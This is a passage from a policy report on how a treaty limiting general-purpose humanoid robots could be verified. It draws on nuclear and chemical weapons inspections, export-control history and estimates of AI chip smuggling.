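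Vaynman and Volpe use two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, outsiders need more information to detect cheating. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. An inspector who looks at one thing is more likely to learn about many others when integration is high.

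They applied these variables to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed over time and count more than once, which makes 29 cases.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to a deal (2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970) | Inspections are risky but often unnecessary (16 cases, including warships and aircraft) |
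| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Inspections are necessary but states can often tolerate them (6 cases, including nuclear technology) | Inspections are both necessary and risky (5 cases) |

The five hardest cases are cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space systems since 1970. Only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no permanent system for verifying compliance. Talks on adding one failed, and Daley points out that ordinary politics contributed, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, export controls and research on defences against biological weapons. The United States knew by the 1990s that the Soviet Union had run an enormous secret biological weapons programme. It still passed up the chance to inspect Russian sites, mainly to protect its own defensive research,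 according to a history of the Soviet programme that Coe and Vaynman cite.

Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Early satellites had been easy to tell apart, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans replied that it was not a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for Moscow to check. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about other American space systems.

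Five cases are too few to prove that technology was decisive, especially since relations between the superpowers also worsened in those years. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the anti-satellite talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. They also explain SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman. They argue that military missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart by the early 1970s, because the missiles sat in underground silos while the rockets had grown larger and used well-known launch sites. Better satellites and more distinctive missiles arrived at about the same time, so we can't tell from this one case which mattered more.

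Vaynman and Volpe wanted to explain agreements on armaments, so their study covers only things that can be weapons or carry them. It excludes components, technologies that only improve a weapon, support equipment and the means of production. Vaynman and Volpe say that including these would have made their results look stronger, since most are widely used, have military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, and are not covered by any treaty. But states often have little reason to limit such technologies, so the absence of a treaty would prove little.

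### A total ban on robots

A humanoid that works in a warehouse is a means of production, so the study does not cover it directly. Drones and motor vehicles are probably the nearest cases it covers, and neither has led to a treaty. A general-purpose robot is even harder to classify as military or civilian, because it can carry ammunition or groceries without any change to its body.

Under a total ban on new general-purpose robots, an inspector who finds one doesn't need to know whether it was meant for an army or a supermarket. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could have done something similar between the world wars by banning the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military. They would then have needed much longer to create mechanised armies, and might have caught violations without inspectors. But civilians would have had no new cars, lorries or tractors.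 Coe and Vaynman's model does not include that kind of economic harm, and they call for more research on such bans. A robot ban would do far less economic harm for now, since few humanoids do useful work yet.

Inspectors would still have to tell robots from the machines that the treaty allows. This is easy for a finished humanoid, but tracing motors and gears would mean visiting car-parts makers and machine-tool companies. Inspection would therefore risk exposing secrets even while the robot industry is small and specialised. A gear maker may depend on a grinding process that it keeps from competitors, and some of its customers may build weapons.

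Exemptions would bring back the problem of telling military robots from civilian ones. If each army could keep 5,000 humanoids for bomb disposal, inspectors would have to count the robots on military bases, where they would also see other equipment. A factory with a legal army contract could make extra robots without attracting attention. If care homes were exempt, someone would have to check that no one had moved their robots to an army depot.

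Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of one hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret weapons change the balance less when both sides already have some. Likewise, ten thousand hidden humanoids would matter less under a cap that let every large state own 100,000 than under a total ban. But they would be harder to notice, because someone would have to count all the humanoids to detect cheating, whereas under a ban a single newly built one is evidence of it.

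Inspections would at first fall mostly on China, which makes most of the robots. Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two states that can each arm and monitor the other, and find that a deal fails if the trade-off between exposing cheating and protecting secrets is too severe for either. Their theory also implies that a state that keeps more secrets from the public has more to lose from admitting inspectors. The Chinese government controls the press and publishes little about its armed forces, so it would probably resist intrusive visits more than South Korea or Japan. An early start would help, because armies and weapons factories do not yet depend on humanoids. Once they do, inspectors would have to enter some of a country's most secret buildings to count robots.

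### Limits of the model

Some of the model's assumptions fit robots badly. For example, it assumes that A learns immediately when B's arming succeeds, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. A state with a hidden robot workforce might prefer to keep quiet and let the workforce build more robots. A would then have to detect the robots themselves, and the condition for a deal without inspectors would be stricter than the one in the formula.

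The model also assumes there are no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say a modest number would not change their results much, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because honest states then risk punishment too. An investigator who saw a sudden rise in gear orders could easily mistake a boom in legal factory robots for a secret humanoid programme.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that inspections cost almost nothing compared with an arms race. That is reasonable for a few missile plants, but regular visits to thousands of workshops and warehouses could be expensive. Their model counts only military harm, whereas robot makers would worry at least as much about trade secrets. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections for this reason during the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the treaty still included inspections.

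### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Improved technology lets inspectors detect more, but Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, finds that whether it helps agreements depends on where the monitoring takes place. Better satellites make agreements easier, because states use them to spy on each other with or without a treaty. Inside a country, the inspected state needs what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, meaning that it can limit what a tool collects and both sides can confirm that the limit holds. A fixed camera can meet this test, whereas human inspectors meet it only in part, because the host can confiscate their notes but can't check what they remember.

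Vaynman thinks AI tools do worse, because states keep their algorithms secret and even the developers can't fully explain what a neural network has learned from the data. She expects 3D printing to have mixed effects, since it lets a state make parts in small, easily hidden workshops but also leaves digital files that an honest producer could show to inspectors.

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. His example is a treaty under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs and give each other records of how they used their chips. Better analysis of those records would help each side find the other's undeclared runs, but it could also reveal a laboratory's schedule, bottlenecks and links to military work. The inspected state can't know what future software will extract from records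 its rival has stored, so it provides less. The rival is then less certain of compliance and asks for more access. Domestic opponents of the treaty use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires even more intrusive inspections.

Daley's historical example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley writes that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, rather than the advice of technical experts. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

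The test-ban talks support Daley's point that politics decides how much proof is enough. They don't show that a better instrument can make an agreement harder to reach, and he gives no case in which one did. In Coe and Vaynman's account of SALT I, better satellites made a deal possible. But those satellites observed from outside, while Daley is concerned with data that a state hands over, where his argument is more persuasive. If a robot-parts maker reported its electricity use and deliveries every week, a rival could estimate how many parts the maker wasted, which suppliers it relied on and how quickly it could restart full production.

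To protect the inspected state's secrets, Daley wants monitoring tools that report whether the state complies and as little else as possible, and that let it check what they collected and kept. He calls this "filterability". Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six narrow tasks, but he says it remains a conjecture that a monitoring system for AI could withstand a hostile government. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the third party, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspections in Iraq gives governments a reason not to.

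Protecting secrets during inspections should be easier for finished humanoids than for AI training, because an inspector at a factory gate can recognise a humanoid without seeing its software or the production line. It would be much harder for gears and motors, because inspectors would need the maker's customer list to learn where the parts went. That list may be one of the secrets the maker most wants to protect.

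## Methods for finding hidden robot production

Inspectors need to know what scale of cheating matters before they can decide how thoroughly to search. One secret humanoid in a laboratory threatens nobody, and finding it would require searching every workshop in the country.

### How many hidden robots would matter

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during production. It also gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal bomb parts.

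| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | as above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | as above | 1 to 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect a diversion of nuclear material in about the time a state would need to convert the material for use in a bomb. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, this conversion time assumes that the state already has the secret facilities it needs, has tested the processes and has made the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The agency can accept a longer detection time where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities.

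The same reasoning could apply to a robot treaty, with a million robots in place of a bomb, since Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population would need millions of robots. The corresponding pessimistic assumption is that the violator's robots can already build more robots. A hidden fleet then has to double log₂(1,000,000 ÷ fleet size) times to reach a million. The table uses doubling times of one year, which is close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, and four months, the shortest that Binder calculates.

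| Hidden fleet | Doublings to reach a million | Time at one year per doubling | Time at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 1.1 years |

A significant quantity of 100,000 robots would be too high, because in the fast case a violator that had reached it would be thirteen months from a million, and governments would need much of that time to confirm the finding and agree on a response. A threshold of 1,000 would be too low, because ten workshops that each finished two robots a week would reach it in a year, and inspectors would spend their time on research projects. Ten thousand is a reasonable compromise, though this is a judgment. A government that feared a coup more than self-sufficient AI might want a much smaller number.

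For 10,000 robots, the nuclear rule would allow a detection time of about two years in the fast case. A treaty should set a shorter goal, partly because Binder's doubling times describe a whole economy, and a state that moved car workers and car factories into robot production could enlarge its fleet faster than those times suggest. A goal of one year seems adequate while people still do most robot assembly, and about three months once robots can do it.

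### Declarations and part accounts

Each state would first declare its robot plants, their capacity, and its stocks of robots and key parts. Any undeclared plant found later would then be a violation, whatever its owner claimed it was for. But a state can leave things out of its declaration. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave them up for destruction. The convention's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in 2017.

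A robot treaty should require states to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it, as the IAEA's revised rule does for nuclear plants. The IAEA's original rule asked for a plant's design normally no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Robot makers can expand well within 180 days. AGIBOT, for example, doubled its total output in about three months.

Iran stopped applying the revised rule in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an inspection, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day and the agency cancelled the visit. Five months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. Inspectors still had not seen it by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about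 Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

A treaty can't require every motor factory to report in as much detail as a humanoid robot plant. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem by sorting chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. A fourth group covers most other organic chemicals. The last column of the table lists suggested robot counterparts.

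| Group | Example | Yearly output that a plant must declare | Yearly output that opens it to routine inspection | Robot counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost any | Almost any | Finished general-purpose robots |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most | Actuators, strain-wave gears, roller screws |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Motors, encoders, magnets |
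| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Car and electronics plants that could assemble robots |

Inspectors can test a declaration by following the parts. For a gear factory, the calculation is

missing gears = opening stock + gears made − gears shipped − gears scrapped − closing stock

The IAEA keeps similar accounts for uranium and plutonium. Gears are easier to account for in one respect, because inspectors can count them. A nuclear fuel plant handles powders and gases, some of which stay in the pipes, so its accounts always contain some measurement error.

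The IAEA's glossary lists ways to falsify such accounts, and most would work for robots. A factory can overstate its shipments or waste, borrow items from another site during an inspection, or stock its shelves with dummies. For example, a factory that makes a million strain-wave gears a year and scraps 1% of them but reports 3% could divert 20,000 gears, enough for about 1,400 humanoids with 14 gears each. The world made only about 2 million such gears in 2024, so the same misreporting at every factory would have supplied fewer than 3,000 humanoids that year, but more gears could be diverted as legal production grows. Inspectors could make falsification harder by weighing the scrap and by counting stocks at all of a company's sites on the same day.

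The closest nuclear parallel to robot production is probably the manufacture of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Workshops assemble them from precision parts, and a state can move these workshops to another building. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it cannot provide any information on how many centrifuges Iran now has, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Inspectors of robot production who lost access for several years would likewise be unable to work out a total from their old records, and would have to find and count the robots.

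### Watching the factory gate

Inspectors can watch what leaves a plant even if they can't follow every part. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk plant in Russia, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile, while Soviet inspectors lived beside the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Each side could station up to 30 people, and the monitoring lasted 13 years, until 2001.

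The inspectors patrolled the fence and checked any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. The Americans could also look inside a missile canister up to eight times a year. They had an X-ray scanner from 1990, but that March the Soviets sent several missiles out unscanned while the two sides were still arguing over how to use it.

Gate monitoring would be harder for robots than for missiles. A missile is too big to leave a plant in a van, but a humanoid would fit in one, and a worker could carry out a hand or forearm in a bag. Gate monitoring would be most useful at a plant allowed to make a fixed number of exempt robots, where inspectors could count finished machines and X-ray a sample of the other boxes for actuators. Gate monitoring would also suit a closed plant, where any regular traffic would be suspicious.

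Gate monitoring can detect production only at the plants that have it. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 over Russia's 9M729 missile, which came from Novator in Yekaterinburg, a different company from the one whose plant US inspectors had monitored. Stationing a 30-person team at each of 1,000 plants would take 30,000 inspectors, so permanent teams make sense only for the few makers that dominate the market.

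Other plants could be monitored with cameras and seals. One type of IAEA seal runs a fibre-optic loop through a door or container and records every opening and closing. Cameras and sensors can send their data to the agency's headquarters if the state agrees. A seal on a thread-grinding machine could show that nobody had restarted it, but the owner could buy another and install it elsewhere.

### Routine and challenge inspections

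Routine inspections check whether a declared plant does what its owner reported. In a car-parts factory, an inspector would look for equipment that only robot production needs, such as rigs for calibrating force sensors or frames that catch a humanoid while it learns to balance. The IAEA similarly lists the essential equipment at each nuclear plant. A company could deceive inspectors by clearing the production line before a visit or by making legal factory arms during it.

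The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has recently planned 241 industry inspections a year. States have declared nearly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection, so the average site would be inspected about once every twenty years, though inspectors visit the most dangerous plants much more often. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear sites far more often. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

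Nuclear inspectors can also find traces of work that has stopped. They wipe surfaces with a clean cloth, and a laboratory checks it for uranium or plutonium particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran that it visited in 2019 and 2020. Robot assembly leaves no comparable trace. Metal shavings and grease from a robot plant would look much like those from any machine shop, and the plant releases no distinctive gas that scientists could detect in the air, as they can with banned CFCs.

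The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of sites that a state has not declared. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council within 12 hours can stop the inspection. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, for a total of about five days.

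Five days is long enough to remove a stock of robots. If a packed humanoid takes up half a cubic metre, 10,000 of them would fill about 60 large lorries. To prevent this, the convention says that within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the accused state must start logging every vehicle that leaves the site. A robot treaty would need that rule and a shorter delay. Removing a whole production line would take longer, but the state could tell inspectors that the empty hall had held something else.

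Inside the site, the two sides negotiate "managed access" under the convention, which eases the trade-off between transparency and security. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and put away papers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Chemical samples can go through an instrument that shows only whether a listed chemical is present. At a robot plant, the host could hide the control screens and the grinding process and still let inspectors open crates.

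No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though several have publicly accused others of violations. Governments probably hold back because an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and clear the accused. The International Atomic Energy Agency can similarly request special inspections. When it requested one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A robot treaty could make inspections less politically risky by choosing some sites at random for short-notice visits, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

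Inspectors also need continued access to meet any inspection goal. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. When the war began in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, or about ten significant quantities. A year later, the agency could not give the size or location of that stock. The EU's diplomatic service said the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian plants.

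### Satellites, electricity and trade records

Satellites can photograph new buildings, car parks and lorries without anyone's permission. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* reports that one company was selling pictures with a resolution of 50 cm by 2020, and that nearly 1,000 very small satellites were operating by April 2021. Some satellites carry infrared sensors that work at night. A government that finds a violation with a secret spy satellite can support its claim with commercial pictures, without revealing how good its own satellites are.

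Satellite images can't show what a factory makes under its roof. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The images gave it a reason to ask for an inspection, but they could not show what the vehicles carried, and Iran did not let inspectors in. A robot maker could avoid that attention by using an existing car-parts plant, where lorries come and go every day. It could also learn when commercial satellites pass overhead and load its lorries at other times.

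Electricity records would reveal little about robot assembly. If testing each humanoid takes ten full charges of a 0.75 kWh battery, testing 10,000 of them would use 75,000 kWh, about as much as seven American homes use in a year. Grinding gears and making magnets take far more power, but legal factories do both. A sudden rise in consumption at a plant that is supposed to be closed would still be a reason to inspect it.

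Customs and purchase records are better for tracing where parts go. The IAEA compares what one state reports sending with what another reports receiving, and sends states a list of mismatches every three months. It omits differences below about 0.002 of a significant quantity. If a significant quantity were 10,000 robots, the equivalent threshold would be the parts for 20 robots, or 280 strain-wave gears.

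Trade records helped to expose Libya's secret nuclear programme. In October 2003, American and British intelligence led officials to the *BBC China*, a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts for the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had been selling nuclear technology for more than a decade. Buyers of robot parts could hide their purchases as Khan's network did, by using front companies, false product descriptions and many small orders.

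Customs data also miss anything that never crosses a border. China makes nearly everything a humanoid needs except most of its roller screws, so a robot built there without them would not appear in foreign trade records. Inspectors in China would therefore need the purchase records of domestic gear makers.

### Finding robots in use

A violator that put 10,000 humanoids to work in shops, warehouses and building sites would have trouble keeping them secret, because customers, drivers and neighbours would see them and many would post pictures. Robots in storage are much harder to find. Ten thousand packed humanoids, stacked five metres high with half the floor left for aisles, would take up about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. A closed military base or a factory with no human staff could hide robots whether they were working or in storage.

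A state could store robots and switch them on as soon as a treaty broke down. Inspectors would have to detect the production of these robots, because a search for robots in use would miss them, and they are some of the most dangerous stocks.

Serial numbers link a robot in use to the plant that made it. The treaty body could issue a number for every legal robot and mark it on the frame and main actuators. Anyone could then check a robot's number against the register, and a robot with no valid number would be evidence of a violation.

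During the Second World War, Allied statisticians used serial numbers from captured tanks to estimate how many the Germans were building. If a maker numbers its products from 1 upwards, and the highest number in a random sample of k items is m, a good estimate of the total is

m + m/k − 1

Statisticians used serial numbers to estimate that Germany built 327 tanks in August 1942. Ordinary intelligence reports had suggested about 1,550, and German records later showed 342. A robot maker could defeat this method by numbering its machines at random or by starting a separate series for secret ones.

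A violator might instead copy identification numbers from legal robots. Suppose there are 100,000 legal humanoids and 10,000 illegal ones, each with a number copied from a different legal robot. If inspectors check s of the 110,000 machines at random, they can expect to find about 10,000 × (s/110,000)² pairs with the same number. The chance of finding at least one pair is about 56% with 1,000 checks and about 96% with 2,000. Checking 2,000 robots is a modest task, but the method works only if the illegal robots are where inspectors can look, and a violator that hid them on a military base would not need to copy numbers.

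Software activation records could cover robots that inspectors never visit. Many robots contact their maker's servers for updates, and the maker could report each new robot's serial number and rough location. The treaty could also require robots to renew their permission to run every few months, as some researchers have proposed for AI chips. Activation records miss robots that never go online. A state could also run its secret robots from its own servers, and a complicit maker could delete entries. The records are therefore better for catching a customer who buys too many robots than a government that builds its own.

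### Reports from insiders

Defectors and exiles have exposed some of the best-hidden weapons programmes. The Soviet Union concealed the scale of its biological weapons work for about fifteen years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group publicly revealed the enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz.

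Robot production would involve many potential witnesses. If assembling and testing a humanoid takes 40 hours of labour, a line that makes 10,000 a year needs about 200 workers. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If each has only a 0.1% chance, the chance of a report falls to 18%. Rewards and offers of asylum could raise these chances, while a police state could push them close to zero. Workers might believe the line was legal, so the treaty body would have to publicise a list of permitted plants.

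Relying on insiders to report violations would become less effective as robots improved. A plant in which robots assembled robots might need only a handful of trusted engineers. If ten people knew about the plant and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of any report that year would be less than 10%. Inspectors would have fewer potential witnesses while faster growth required them to detect violations sooner.

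### Choosing which plants to visit

If one of 1,000 plants hides a robot line and inspectors visit n of them at random, the chance of missing it is 1 − n/1,000. A 90% chance of finding it therefore takes 900 visits.

With several hidden lines, inspectors need to find only one to prove a violation. If N is the number of plants and k the number of hidden lines, the chance that n visits miss the first line is (N − n)/N. Once they have missed that one, the chance that they also miss the second is (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for each further line. When N is much larger than k, the product of these fractions is close to

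(1 − n/N)ᵏ

Setting this equal to 0.1, for a 90% chance of success, gives

n ≈ N × (1 − 0.1^(1/k))

If five of 1,000 plants had hidden lines, inspectors would need to visit about 369 plants at random to have a 90% chance of finding at least one line (1 − 0.1^(1/5) ≈ 0.369). If they made 241 visits a year, as the chemical inspectorate does, they would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one in a year. If there were only one hidden line, the chance would be about 24%.

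Inspectors can make fewer visits by using part records and tips to decide where to look. The next table assumes that they have narrowed the search to 100 suspicious plants.

| Situation | Visits for a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| One hidden line, no shortlist | 900 |
| Five hidden lines, no shortlist | 369 |
| Five hidden lines, no shortlist, and one visit in five to a guilty plant finds nothing | about 460 |
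| Five hidden lines, all on the shortlist | 37 |
| Five hidden lines, three of them on the shortlist | 54 |
| One hidden line, with an 80% chance that it is on the shortlist | 550 |

With five hidden lines, even an incomplete shortlist saves more than 300 visits. The shortlist helps less with only one hidden line, because visiting all 100 plants on it gives inspectors only an 80% chance of finding it. To reach 90%, they also have to visit half of the other 900 plants. A tip that names one plant and is as likely to be right as wrong gives inspectors a 50% chance of success after a single visit, but if it is wrong, they have to go back to searching at random.

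A violator might put all its production in one place to avoid detection by random visits. A single line that makes 10,000 robots a year is harder to find this way than five lines that make 2,000 each. But the site would need about 200 workers and, if the robots use strain-wave gears, 140,000 gears a year, which would make it easier to find through insiders and part records. One successful visit could also expose the whole programme. Inspectors who combine random visits with part records and insider reports can force the violator to choose between these risks.

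That many visits would be feasible, since the nuclear agency's 3,000 activities a year are more than three times the 900 visits in the hardest case. The calculation's weakest assumption is that the hidden line is in one of the 1,000 plants. A state could put it in an unlisted warehouse, and then visiting all 1,000 plants would not find it. The nuclear agency has the same difficulty when it assesses whole countries. For 2024 it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with its most extensive inspection agreements, according to a summary by Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA. In another 61, it found no sign that declared material had been diverted, but it was still assessing whether there was anything undeclared.

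## What export controls and import bans achieve

A government that can't get inspectors into a rival's factories can still stop its own companies from selling the rival the machines and parts those factories need. It does this with export controls, which require a licence to sell listed goods abroad. Suppose a German company wants to sell a thread-grinding machine to a gear factory in Thailand. It checks its government's control list, which describes goods by features such as accuracy. If the machine is listed, the company applies for a licence and states who will use it and for what. Officials investigate the buyer, and they may refuse the sale, attach conditions or visit the factory afterwards. A company that lies on the form may be fined or lose its right to export, and its managers may go to prison. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide version of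 this system for AI chips, with a limit on how many each buyer can purchase.

An export control is easier to start than a moratorium because the target country doesn't have to agree to it. The controlling state also gives up little beyond some sales, since its own companies can still make and buy the goods. But the target has promised nothing, so it has a strong incentive to smuggle the goods or learn to make them.

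### CoCom and the submarine propellers

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body in Paris that was not established by treaty. At its largest it had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of arms, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell one of the more sensitive items to the Soviet Union needed the consent of all the others.

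CoCom's best-known failure involved machine tools. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines for about $17 million. The machines could cut ship propellers by moving along nine axes. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the computers that controlled the machines. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese authorities that it was exporting simpler two-axis lathes. The milling machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad in 1982 and 1983.

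The sale came to light because Hitori Kumagai, who had worked for the trading company that arranged it, wrote to CoCom in December 1985. When Japan's trade ministry asked Toshiba Machine about the letter, the company denied everything, and the ministry dropped the matter. The Japanese police investigated only after American pressure, and the public learned of the sale in spring 1987, more than three years after the last of the four machines arrived.

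American officials claimed that the machines had let the Soviet navy make quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to find. Members of Congress estimated that restoring the American lead could cost as much as $30 billion. Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. A Japanese court fined the company 2 million yen, about a thousandth of what the Soviet Union had paid for the machines, and gave two managers suspended sentences.

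The $30 billion figure is hard to defend. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the 1970s, before the machines arrived. The Soviets had also learned how easily the US Navy could follow their submarines from John Walker, an American spy who had been selling them naval secrets since the late 1960s. Norwegian police found that French and other Western European companies had sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools with Kongsberg controllers, in some cases years before Toshiba Machine did. The four machines probably improved later propellers, but the largest damage claims assume that the Soviet navy had no other way to get the same result.

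A robot maker could also misdescribe its equipment on an export form, as Toshiba Machine did. A production line for humanoid gears looks much like one for factory-arm gears on paper, so an official who checks only with the exporter could miss the deception.

### Wassenaar and the missile regime

Thirty-three states set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, in 1996, and it now has 42 members. Members agree on control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. A member that refuses a sale informs the others, which can still sell the same item to the same buyer. Russia is a member, but China is not. Since 2022 Russia has blocked most new entries to the control lists, so the United States and several allies have adopted matching controls outside the arrangement.

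The Wassenaar list's entry for robots would not cover most of today's humanoids. It covers robots designed to work among explosives, withstand very high radiation or operate above 30,000 metres. An older version also covered robots that could analyse a scene in three dimensions in real time. Members dropped that part, which would have come closest to describing a modern general-purpose robot. The list also covers accurate machine tools, especially those that can move along five axes at once. Its entry for gear-finishing machines applies to gears more than 1.25 metres across, which are used in warships and are far too large for a robot's joints.

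The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 with seven countries and now has 35. It works by consensus and leaves licensing to each member. Its strictest category covers rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of these and all exports of factories for making them. The regime covers some machines for making rocket parts, but it has no general entry for ground robots.

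| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement | Missile Technology Control Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1949–1994 | since 1996 | since 1987 |
| Members | up to 17 | 42 | 35 |
| Russia | target, as the Soviet Union | member | member since 1995 |
| China | target | outside | outside, but says it follows the original guidelines |
| Can one member stop another's sale? | yes, for the more sensitive goods | no | no |
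| Would it cover a warehouse humanoid? | – | no | no |

The Missile Technology Control Regime has a mixed record. American pressure helped end Argentina's Condor II missile program in the early 1990s, but North Korea and Iran built missiles anyway. Members can also reinterpret the rules when the rules limit their sales. In 2020 the United States wanted to export more large drones but couldn't persuade the other members to relax the limits, so it announced that it would treat the slower ones as part of the less restricted category.

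A robot treaty would need more than either regime offers, because China makes most humanoids but belongs to neither, and neither limits what members build at home. The missile regime's ban on exporting whole factories is still worth copying, to stop Chinese companies from moving robot production lines abroad during a halt.

### Controls on AI chips since 2022

The United States has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and also restricts the machines that make such chips. A year later it tightened the rules to close loopholes, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on, but don't provide, the ability to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through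 a third country, and stop restricted companies from renting the same computing power or combining many weaker chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that AI chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of those, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist earlier estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025).

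These ranges suggest that hidden robots would be hard to count. Epoch's upper estimate is more than five times its lower one, even though a few American companies design most of the chips and a handful of factories make them. Customs records give a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion there. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though differences in how the two countries classify goods in transit could explain some of it.

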